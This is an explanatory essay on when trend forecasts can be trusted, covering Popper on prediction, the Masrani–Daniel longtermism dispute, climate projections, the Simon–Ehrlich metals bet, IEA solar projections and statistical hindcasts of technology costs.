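Popper also explained why astronomers can predict eclipses years ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that scientific predictions are usually conditional, saying that if X happens, Y will follow. To predict Y unconditionally, a scientist has to know that the conditions will stay in place. Astronomers know this because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Human society is none of these, so Popper concluded that being able to predict eclipses is no reason to expect that we can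 predict revolutions.

### Predicting what nobody knows yet

In the preface to the book, Popper added an argument that he considered a logical refutation of historicism. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". So nobody can predict the course of history by such methods, and there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.

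The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration of the second step. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the axle. By describing the wheel, the forecaster has already invented it, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years.

Popper limited his conclusion to historical developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. Economists can still test their theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

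The argument also applies more clearly to the content of a discovery than to its effect on a measured quantity, and this limit matters for exponential trends. MacIntyre's forecaster could have said "within ten years somebody will find an easier way to move stones" without inventing anything. Similarly, Moore forecast the number of components for 1975, which engineers could reach by methods he hadn't thought of. But nobody can deduce such a forecast from a theory of discovery. It rests on an inductive argument from the fact that people have kept finding improvements, and Popper rejected induction altogether.

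Popper only needs the conditional claim that if future discoveries change the course of history, nobody can predict that course in advance. His argument therefore doesn't have to undermine itself by projecting a past pattern, the influence of knowledge on history, as its first step seems to do.

### Degree or kind

In 2021 Popper's argument was central to a dispute about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do. Vaden Masrani had used Popper against longtermism in an earlier essay. Max Daniel of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute replied that if Popper's argument ruled out long-range forecasts about AI, it would also rule out forecasts of climate change. He accepted that AI is harder to predict than the climate of 2100, but thought the two problems differ only in degree.

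Daniel said that forecasters can use laws and trends for both climate and computing. They can say that if current trends continue without intervention, the Earth will be uninhabitable in a certain number of years, or that if Moore's law continues, computing power equal to a human brain's will cost a certain number of dollars by a given year.

Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, answered that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts, because climate forecasts use laws and AI forecasts use only trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because gravity will still work as it does now. He argued that climate scientists similarly rely on the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a law of thermodynamics by which warmer air can hold more water vapour. No comparable law guarantees that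 the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling.

Both of Daniel's sentences begin with "if", so they are conditional projections, like the 1960 calculation of an infinite population. Masrani read them as assuming that a trend will last forever. His objection applies once somebody treats the condition as true in order to make plans, as Daniel wanted to do.

Masrani also wrote that he didn't object to extrapolating trends, as long as nobody extends them "arbitrarily far into the future". He gave no limit, but in the same essay his example of a completely nonsensical prediction was "we will have AGI in the next 50 years". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Fifty years is a long time but not arbitrarily long, so he would need a separate reason to rule out that forecast.

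### From people to temperature

How much of a climate projection rests on physical law? A simple one has five steps.

1. Emissions. The carbon dioxide (CO2) that people emit equals population × income per person × energy used per unit of income × CO2 per unit of energy. The multiplication is true by definition. The four numbers for 2100 depend on births, economic growth, technology and policy.
2. Concentration. Oceans and plants absorb part of the CO2, and the rest stays in the air. This is chemistry and biology, with some uncertainty about how much a warmer world will absorb.
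3. Trapped heat. CO2 absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise escape to space. Each doubling of the concentration traps about the same additional amount of heat.
4. Temperature. By the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. Water vapour is also a greenhouse gas, so it adds to the warming. Clouds change too, but scientists find their effect harder to calculate.
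5. Consequences. Whether a hotter place becomes "uninhabitable" depends partly on what people there can build and afford.

Masrani's laws cover most of steps 2 to 4 but can't supply the numbers in step 1. Suppose population grows by 1% a year and income per person by 2%, while energy per unit of income falls by 1.5% and CO2 per unit of energy by 0.5%. Emissions then grow by about 1% a year and more than double in 80 years. If energy per unit of income falls by 2.5% a year instead, emissions end up slightly below where they started. No law of physics determines which will happen. It depends partly on future inventions, which Popper said nobody could predict.

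Past measurements of CO2 don't determine the path either. Masrani quotes figures from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*: about 315 parts per million (ppm) in 1959 and 390 in 2011. Before industrialisation the level was about 280. Suppose that each doubling eventually warms the Earth by 3°C, a middle estimate. The warming since pre-industrial times is then

ΔT = 3 × log2(C/280)

where C is the concentration. The table extends the two measurements to 2100 in four ways.

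| What stays the same after 2011 | CO2 in 2100 (ppm) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| The level | 390 | 1.4°C |
| The yearly increase | 518 | 2.7°C |
| The percentage growth of the whole concentration | 562 | 3.0°C |
| The percentage growth of the excess over 280 | 1,061 | 5.8°C |

These aren't serious forecasts, because they use only two data points and the first row would have required a steep cut in emissions. But all four use the same measurements and physics, and the highest result is about four times the lowest. Uncertainty about the physics matters less here. If a doubling causes 2.5°C or 4°C of warming instead of 3°C, the third row changes to 2.5°C or 4°C.

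Climate scientists usually calculate warming separately for several assumed paths of emissions. Each result is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper approved of. To turn one into an unconditional forecast for 2100, somebody has to say which path people will follow. The climate also fails Popper's test for unconditional predictions, because it isn't isolated from human society.

Masrani came close to admitting this in an appendix. Following Silver, he reported that scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, were absolutely certain only that the greenhouse effect exists and that more greenhouse gas would strengthen it and raise temperatures. He thought predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead were basically meaningless. That goes too far, because a calculation for a stated path of emissions can be very informative. His view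 also weakens his reply to Daniel, who had compared AI forecasts with predictions of the climate in 2100, the kind Masrani rejects.

Daniel was right that a dated climate forecast needs trends as well as laws. He also pointed out that even a conditional forecast depends on prior assumptions about how much a given amount of CO2 warms the Earth. But Masrani was right about an important difference between climate and AI forecasts. No known law links the price of computing to the intelligence of machines, but physics links CO2 concentration to temperature, so "if CO2 doubles, the Earth will warm" has strong support whether or not CO2 doubles.

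### Why trust a law?

Masrani wrote that we can safely assume laws will hold in the distant future. But the evidence for laws also comes from the past, so Hume's argument applies to them too. For example, John Tyndall is usually credited with proving the greenhouse effect in 1859, but calling it a law of nature assumes that it will still hold in 2100.

Popper accepted Hume's argument but thought science doesn't need inductive support. Scientists propose bold theories and then try to refute them, and a single counterexample deductively refutes a universal claim. Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had passed severe tests. Carvalho (2011) explains that corroboration is only a record of the tests a theory has passed and doesn't make the theory more probable. Scientists use this record to choose between rival theories, preferring the best corroborated one.

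Wesley Salmon, who had also objected to Black's defence of induction, thought this left scientists unable to justify any prediction. He first put the problem to Popper's followers in 1965, saying that science either uses induction or lacks predictive content. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) argued that if scientists test a generalisation and find no counterexample, they can deduce only that they haven't refuted it. At this stage, he wrote, "we have no basis for rational prediction" (quoted in *Salmon on rational prediction*, 2020).

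A theory makes predictions about the future, but so do its rivals. The theories "CO2 always absorbs infrared radiation" and "CO2 absorbs infrared radiation only until 2050" have passed the same tests, as with "green" and "grue". If corroboration is only a record of past tests, it gives no reason to rely on the first theory's prediction for 2100 over the second's.

J. W. N. Watkins, a follower of Popper, replied that science can provide a basis for rational prediction without induction, and Popper endorsed his reply. Salmon answered them both in *Rational Prediction*. A more recent defence of Popper, *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), holds that the existence of regularities in the world is itself a conjecture, which people should keep as long as it withstands criticism.

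Popper's defenders can object that the 2050 theory's date is arbitrary and that nothing in physics explains why the absorption would stop. That is a good reason to prefer the simpler theory as an explanation, but Salmon asked about prediction. An arbitrary date makes the theory less likely to be true only if the world tends to follow simple laws. We could learn that from experience, but Popper doesn't allow this, and if we merely conjecture it, someone planning a sea wall still has no reason to rely on it. *Die with Your Boots on*, an essay on how to estimate the future, concludes that Popper's account "cannot be the whole story", since corroboration doesn't allow anyone to infer that a theory will hold in future.

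The problem affects Masrani because he combines Popper's view of evidence with confidence in physical laws. Elsewhere in his essay, he writes that evidence can only tell us what doesn't work. If so, Tyndall's experiments give us no reason to expect warming. But if past tests do give us reason to rely on a law, then past data can also give us some reason to expect a trend to continue. In that case, Masrani can't dismiss trends merely because they are patterns in past data.

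He can still say, correctly, that laws have much better support. Scientists have measured how CO2 absorbs radiation in laboratories and in the atmosphere, at many concentrations, and anyone who doubts the results can repeat the measurements. But the history of chip-making has happened only once. Popper compared this to studying a single caterpillar, which would never let an observer predict that it would become a butterfly. Someone who has seen other caterpillars turn into butterflies can make the prediction, but is using induction to do so.

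### The bet on five metals

In 1980 Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon, who trusted different trends, bet money on the future prices of raw materials. Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to use up resources and drive up their prices. Simon, an economist, expected prices to fall because people respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. He let Ehrlich choose the materials.

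Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and took the amount of each that $200 would buy in September 1980, $1,000 worth in all. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen by September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen. The price fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), all five metals had become cheaper in real terms, though nickel and chromium would have been more expensive if the bet had ended in 1989.

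Simon said in Reason's *Does Doom Loom?* (1984) that even Ehrlich agreed resources had become more available throughout history, but thought this was about to end. Ehrlich doubted the price trend because of another trend, the growth of population and consumption. Simon doubted that this growth would make metals scarce. Each had a reason for trusting one trend over the other, so neither undermined his own position or was guilty of special pleading.

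Simon later stated his rule for extrapolating a price trend in *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource 2*. The forecaster first asks whether there is any convincing reason to think that the coming period will differ from the past, going back as far as the data allow. If there isn't, and the trend has a reasonable explanation, the forecaster should project it. The forecaster may also project it without a solid explanation if the data are overwhelming.

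This is a rule for selective doubt, and its first question is close to Popper's advice to look for conditions under which a trend would disappear. For metals, Simon answered that miners move to poorer ores over time, which raises costs, but that technology had more than made up for this and seemed to be developing faster than before. He was predicting that knowledge would grow without saying what anyone would discover. He seems to have been right about copper. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes its fall in price during the 1980s to a new method of extraction.

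Simon knew that long trends can reverse, and in 1984 he gave the number of horses in the United States as an example. So he looked for a deeper explanation of falling resource prices, and found one in the economist Friedrich Hayek. Societies with customs that increased their resources survived, he argued, and if our ancestors had used up their supplies of plants, animals and flint, we wouldn't be here. But any society that still exists can say this, including one that is about to run out of something. Ehrlich made a similar point about the bet. According to Donella Meadows, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. But this comparison assumes that metals were going to run out, which is what the two men disagreed about.

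Simon also reversed Masrani's preference for physics over trends. He wrote that to forecast a racehorse's speed, one should look at its past races and not at its bones. He likewise trusted past prices over estimates of how much metal was in the ground. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on the dangers of continued growth, had estimated from known reserves that the world's aluminium would last at most 49 years. But companies look for new deposits as they need them. In *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, Simon notes that American copper reserves were enough for 40 years of production in 1934 and 57 in 1974. Unlike the heat a CO2 molecule absorbs, the amount of copper people can use depends on what they learn to find and extract. So a forecaster should prefer physics to a trend only where the physics determines most of the outcome.

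Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the bet in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of 84 bets lasting 25 years. The decade Simon bet on was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and the decade ending in 2008 was his best. Since the periods overlap, a single boom in metal prices can win Ehrlich several bets. In an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite, which used ten separate decades of the twentieth century, Simon would have won five by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century. Our World in Data scored each metal separately and also found a roughly even split.

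These results count against Simon's rule. He claimed that metals had been getting cheaper relative to both wages and other consumer goods for as long as anyone had kept records. The bet adjusted for consumer prices, and by that measure the five metals cost about as much now as in 1900, although the world produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This also counts against Ehrlich's theory, because such a rise in production should have made the metals much more expensive if they were running out.

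A metal's price relative to wages can fall steadily even if its real price never changes. If wages rise 1.5% a year faster than consumer prices and the metal's price only keeps pace with consumer prices, an hour's work buys twice as much of the metal after about 47 years. Simon's trend looks much stronger when prices are compared with wages, which he regarded as the most important measure. But over ten years, this wage growth would lower the metal's price relative to wages by only about 14%, which a single boom in metal prices could easily outweigh.

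## Solar power and technology costs: testing trend forecasts against outcomes

Kiel and colleagues replayed the bet between Simon and Ehrlich over many past decades. A similar exercise can test the claim that trend forecasts usually fail. It requires a set of trend forecasts, their outcomes, and a rival forecasting method, because anyone who rejects a trend forecast normally expects some other value.

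The best-known record of this kind concerns solar power, where the forecasters who declined to extend an exponential trend made the bigger mistake.

### Solar projections and actual installations

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments on energy and publishes long-range projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. In the 2010 edition, it projected that the world would add less than 10 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year and have about 85 GW by the end of 2017, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables* (2018). (A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt.) The world actually had 402 GW by then, nearly five times as much.

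Later editions repeated the mistake. The researcher Auke Hoekstra charted them for several years, and Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reproduces his chart. In the agency's main scenario, yearly installations stayed at about their current level. Installations then grew, and the next edition projected a flat line from the new level. Other forecasters also underestimated growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but the industry installed about 135 GW in 2020.

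Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every Outlook from 1993 to 2022. They wrote in pv magazine in April 2025 that the agency's projections had been largely accurate for total energy demand but far too low for solar power.

| Projection | Projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2010: solar capacity at the end of 2017 | about 85 GW | 402 GW |
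| IEA, 2010: nuclear capacity at the end of 2017 | 470 GW | 353 GW |
| IEA, 2018: solar capacity added per year over the next two decades | about 100 GW | 593 GW in 2024 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019: most solar capacity added in any year through 2024 | 120–125 GW | 593 GW in 2024 |
| IEA, 2022, net-zero scenario: most solar capacity added in any year up to 2050 | 657 GW, in 2040 | 593 GW already in 2024 |

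Forecasting flat yearly installations is also an extrapolation, since total capacity then rises in a straight line, as in the forecasts Kurzweil complained about. The alternative was to assume a constant percentage growth rate. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) puts the average growth of solar generation over thirty years at 44% a year. If installations had grown at that rate from 99 GW in 2017, they would have reached about 1,270 GW in 2024. They reached 593 GW, growing about 29% a year. The exponential forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about two, and the flat forecast was too low by a factor of six.

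A bolder exponential forecast did worse. In *How predictable is technological progress*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) noted that simply extending solar energy's growth would bring it to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. By pv magazine's figures, that would take well over 10,000 GW. Even if the world had added 593 GW every year from 2018 to 2024, it would have had only about 4,600 GW at the end of 2024, so the forecast will almost certainly miss by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential, and they gave no error estimate for this extrapolation.

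### Scenarios that were not forecasts

The IEA told DW that its critics misunderstood the Outlook, which contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. In the New Policies Scenario, the main one at the time, governments keep their current policies and renew them when they expire. The projection is conditional on those policies, so if governments adopt stronger ones and solar power grows faster, it may still have been right about what would have happened otherwise. The agency could cite China, whose policy changes had transformed the market.

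The defence works only if the projection follows from its condition, and Koomey doubted that it did. Solar panels had become 20 to 25% cheaper with each doubling of the total ever produced. If the world added 100 GW a year for twenty years, the total would grow from about 400 GW to 2,400 GW, or roughly 2.6 doublings. Panels would then cost about half as much, yet in the scenario annual demand would not rise. Koomey also asked why growth should stop under the same policy if that policy had caused it. He suspected that the agency's model had built-in limits on how much solar power a grid could absorb. He and his colleagues had found such limits for wind in an American government model, where the limits held wind power down even under high carbon taxes.

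The agency's corrections also suggest a fault in the model. According to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*, the IEA's 2020 Outlook changed its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, which substantially raised the projected growth. Financing costs are not a government policy, so even a reader who accepted the condition about policies would have had too low a projection.

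Scenarios that assumed much stronger policies also underestimated solar power's progress. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in solar system costs between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams with models of the kind that inform international climate policy. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. At that rate, a system becomes 80% cheaper over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Since none of the projections came near the outcome, the problem probably lies in how the models connect policy to cost rather than in the choice of policies.

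Some of the agency's critics suspect political bias towards nuclear and fossil energy, and the 2010 figures in the table fit that suspicion. But commercial forecasters, whose customers include the solar industry, also made forecasts that were too low. The IEA also had to repeatedly raise its shorter-term projections, which it does present as forecasts. pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes a critic who summed up the agency's defence as "it's not a forecast and any error you find must be attributed to that". The complaint is fair if the agency excuses every error by saying its figures aren't forecasts. The IEA described its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets function", which outsiders can check.

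### Testing many technologies at once

Solar power became famous because it grew so much, so it can't show how well trend forecasts do in general. Researchers test that by hindcasting, which means picking a past date, fitting a trend only to earlier data, and comparing its forecast with what happened afterwards.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested trend forecasts against outcomes for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, with records of 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas for the cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a kilowatt-hour. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage per year. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production,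 such as Koomey's figure of 20 to 25%.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well. The economist William Nordhaus had combined the two in one formula, which fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then eliminating time gives

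cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. For solar power, with costs falling by about 10% a year and production growing by 44%, the formula gives a fall of about 18% per doubling, close to Koomey's range. The laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing at its old rate, and the data contained too few such cases to tell them apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) later confirmed that Wright's law has only a slight advantage. It also found that when one law predicts too high a cost, the other usually does too, so their agreement about a future cost is weak confirmation of either.

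### How large an error to expect

Farmer and Lafond went further and asked how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They imagined a sceptic who hears that solar power will keep getting cheaper and asks how anyone knows it won't get more expensive again. They answered with a probability calculated from a simple model.

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock whose standard deviation is σ:

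y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

If μ is −0.1, the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. The forecaster doesn't know μ, so she averages the last *m* yearly changes and assumes that average will hold for the next τ years. Her forecast can be wrong in two ways.

- New shocks accumulate. Each one adds σ² to the variance of the error, so τ of them add τσ².
- Her estimate of the drift is off because past shocks affected it. An average of *m* changes has variance σ²/m. She multiplies the average by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²σ²/m.

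The past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add up:

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ equals *m*, so a forecaster who looks as far ahead as her record goes back should expect as much error from misjudging the trend as from future surprises.

With σ = 0.1 and twenty past changes, the bracket at ten years is 10 + 100/20 = 15. Its square root is 3.87, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.387 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of e^0.387 ≈ 1.5 in cost. At twenty years the bracket is 40 and the factor is 1.9. About a third of forecasts would be too high or too low by more than these factors.

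The third column of the table allows for autocorrelation: a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks take longer to cancel out. The last column shows how much cheaper the technology would become if μ = −0.1 held exactly.

| Years ahead | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, autocorrelated shocks | Fall in cost from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
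| 5 | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 10 | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 20 | 1.9-fold | 2.4-fold | 7.4-fold |

Forecasts of a technology's specific cost become less accurate further into the future, but the forecast that it will be cheaper becomes more reliable, because the expected fall in cost grows faster than the forecast error. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 past changes in cost, with a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15. They calculated a 5% probability that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

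They checked the model by hindcasting 53 technologies. Using only five yearly changes for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, and the errors grew with the forecast horizon τ much as the formula predicts. With independent shocks, though, the formula gave only about half the actual mean squared error. They therefore chose the autocorrelation strength that best matched the errors, so the match in overall size is partly due to fitting. But fitting one parameter could not guarantee a good match at all twenty horizons, so the test still supports the model. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

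### What the formula leaves out

The formula allows for uncertainty about the drift but assumes that the drift stays constant. If the yearly fall in cost drops from 10% to 5% just after the forecast, the forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.6 after ten years and 2.7 after twenty, even without shocks. Farmer and Lafond didn't model such breaks. They argued that the hindcasts already include the effects of past breaks, which were not large and common enough to spoil the forecasts. That argument supports new forecasts only if breaks remain as rare as they were in the sample.

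Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They used each technology's full record to decide, so their test had the benefit of hindsight, whereas a forecaster at the time would have backed some technologies that failed to improve. The remaining sample is mostly chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those records end before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

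Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies don't get cheaper. Fossil fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago after adjusting for inflation, because better extraction methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Carbon capture and storage has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. The hindcasts therefore support extending an established fall in cost, but they give no reason to expect that a new technology's cost will start to fall.

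Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, σ is roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A technology with a drift of −0.5 would have a σ of about 0.4, and its typical ten-year forecast error would be a factor of 4.7 even with independent shocks. The trend would still be informative, because it would cut the cost by a factor of about 150 over those ten years. But someone who applied a slow technology's forecast error to a fast one would be much too confident.

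Tests of Wright's law can also use information that real forecasters lack, because the law predicts cost from cumulative production, which isn't known in advance. In their hindcasts for solar power, wind and batteries, Way and colleagues used the actual later production. Most of the outcomes fell within the 95% ranges, which is good evidence for the conditional claim that costs will fall this far if people build this much. A forecaster in 2010 would have needed a projection of how much people would build, and the projections discussed earlier were inaccurate.

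### Experts, floors and ceilings

Models that extended past trends by Wright's or Moore's law forecast the 2019 costs of six energy technologies better overall than experts did, according to *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021). The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. People who know a technology well may still see a change coming that a trend line would miss, but *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also reports that experts' forecasts of technology are often inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

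But Meng and colleagues also found that all the methods, including the trend models, underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. They think government policies and other changes across the energy sector probably explain the underestimates. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models assume that the past rate of change is the best predictor of the future rate. In this case progress was faster than the past rate, so people who doubted that the rate would continue were right, although most of them probably expected a slowdown. The sample is also small, with six technologies from one sector and one final year, and a single wave of policy could have affected them all.

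By 2010, solar costs had been falling by about 10% a year for several decades. A forecaster who extended that rate to 2020 would have predicted a cost about 1.8 times too high, while the average of the 2,905 model projections was about 3.9 times too high.

The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested a social reason for the experts' caution. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, he said experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in prices over ten years, though solar prices had fallen that fast. He also thought prices might reach a lower limit. Solar prices had risen early in 2021 because polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, had become much more expensive.

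Many modellers assume a floor, a cost below which a technology can never fall. Some floor must exist, because making a panel will always cost something, but Way and colleagues show that solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors in published models, and they know of no empirical evidence for those floors. These modellers assumed that a trend would level off just when they looked at it, a mistake that *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* warns against. Another of the essay's examples is the UN's birth-rate projections, which repeatedly showed the decline easing in countries where births kept falling. These cases were chosen because they are embarrassing, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. The essay also describes the airspeed record, which did level off when the last type of engine reached its limit.

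Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found a statistical reason why forecasters expect growth to level off sooner than it does. When analysts fit an S-shaped curve to the first part of a technology's growth, standard methods tend to put the ceiling too low, and can still do so after 30% of the growth has taken place. Because the errors tend to be in the same direction, an analyst can correct for them.

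Wagenvoort then used 120 historical records of growth to forecast solar power. His median for 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly three times the figure in the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario. His 90% range is 13,000 to 470,000, so the IEA's figure is well inside it. For wind, the same method gives a median of 5,000, below what many climate scenarios require, so forecasts based on past trends are sometimes the more pessimistic ones.

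*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) says that many cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. *The structure of technological learning* shows that cost forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, depend on whose production counts as experience. Analysts who assume the same learning rate can forecast very different costs if they disagree about whether a manufacturer learns from other designs and other countries.

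### Damped trends and contrary trends

Technology costs are an unusual kind of data. The broadest tests of forecasting methods are the M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Researchers forecast the last part of many real data series, mostly from business and economics, and the organisers compare the forecasts with the actual values, which they had withheld.

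These contests showed that forecasts are usually more accurate when the trend is damped, which means projecting a little less growth each year. With a damping factor φ, the first year's growth is φ times the estimated trend, the second year's is φ² times, and so on. In the third competition, in 2000, and the fourth, in 2018, the damped version of a standard method was more accurate on average than the undamped version.

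Damping greatly lowers an exponential forecast. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year and φ is 0.9, applied to the logarithm. After ten years the damped forecast is a 58-fold increase, while the undamped one is 1,024-fold. The damped forecast never exceeds 512-fold at any horizon, because the yearly contributions of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on add up to 9 doublings. Forecasters who cite the general record of trend forecasting to support an exponential forecast have to accept that damped forecasts have done better in that record.

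She could reply that yearly series in the competitions were forecast at most six years ahead, and that few of them tracked technologies with a long, steady fall in cost. Damping would have made the 2010 forecasts of solar costs worse. Her reply is reasonable because the hindcasts on technologies match her case more closely.

In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy proposed a rule for deciding when to extend a trend. Before looking at the forecast, the forecaster writes down whether the known causes are pushing the quantity up or down. If the recent trend runs against those causes, the forecaster does not extend it. Armstrong and Collopy found that the rule reduced errors on series from the first M-competition.

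According to Nagy and colleagues, solar costs had been rising for several years before 2010, partly because materials had become more expensive, and industry experts expected the rise to be brief. Manufacturers were still gaining experience and building larger factories, which pushes costs down. A forecaster following the rule would not have extended the rise. Nagy and colleagues fitted the whole record from 1977 and forecast a fall. The rule also does not support the flat projections of solar installations, because falling costs and supportive policies were reinforcing the growth trend.

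### Trusting one class of trends and doubting another

We can use this evidence to say when to extend a trend and when to expect no change. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's model with σ = 0.1, twenty past changes and their autocorrelation. A forecast counts as a failure if it misses by more than a factor of two.

| Method | Cost is really falling by about 10% a year | Cost really has no trend |
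|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend, 10 years | 18% fail | 18% fail |
| Extend the trend, 20 years | 42% fail | 42% fail |
| Expect no change, 10 years | 76% fail | 10% fail |
| Expect no change, 20 years | 98% fail | 26% fail |

Whether it is better to extend a past trend or to expect no change depends on the technology. If most technologies have no trend, extending whatever slope appears in the data will usually give worse forecasts than expecting no change. But for a technology that really is improving, expecting no change is much worse. A forecaster can therefore distrust trends in the price of coal and trust the trend in the cost of solar panels without making an arbitrary exception for solar, because the two belong to classes with different records.

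The statistical reading of the doubt, that trend forecasts usually fail, is too broad to be useful. For improving technologies, it is false here if failure means missing by a factor of two, though it would be true if failure meant missing by more than a few percent. It also seems true of some other trends. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar power has grown recently, and then stopped growing. Way and colleagues point out that nuclear power's costs had not been falling, whereas the costs of solar power, wind and batteries have fallen as these technologies have grown. On this evidence, a growth trend deserves more trust when the product is also getting cheaper.

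A forecaster still has to choose a reference class, and she can easily choose one that gives the answer she wants. Most sources of energy have not become cheaper over the long run, but many small products that factories make in huge numbers have, and solar power belongs to both classes. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method from Sievert and colleagues that makes this choice less arbitrary. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, and the forecast is then based on the record of technologies with similar ratings. Because the experts rate the technology rather than predict its costs, a forecaster can't so easily pick the class to suit the result. For solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected cost ranges overlapped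 the actual costs by 83 to 100%.

Hume's problem still applies to inferring future errors from past ones. Farmer and Lafond assume that every technology follows the same kind of random process and will continue to do so. They could learn more about how that process has behaved from a longer record of hindcasts, but not whether it will continue. Forecasters can check the assumption against each new year's costs, and they may find that it has failed. In Meng and colleagues' test, actual costs in 2019 were lower than the central forecasts for almost every technology, which would be unlikely if the errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low.

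## Hanson and Yudkowsky on events said to have no precedent

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since at least 2005 about events said to be unlike anything before them, mostly with advanced AI in mind. Knowing which past cases to look up is harder for such an event than for the cost of solar power, which a forecaster can compare with the past costs of dozens of other technologies.

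Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how far to trust the outside view, which means judging a case by the outcomes of similar past cases (its reference class). The inside view means reasoning from the details of the case itself. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes experiments in which the outside view did better. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. In a study of Christmas shopping, people who first described detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail made the forecasts worse.

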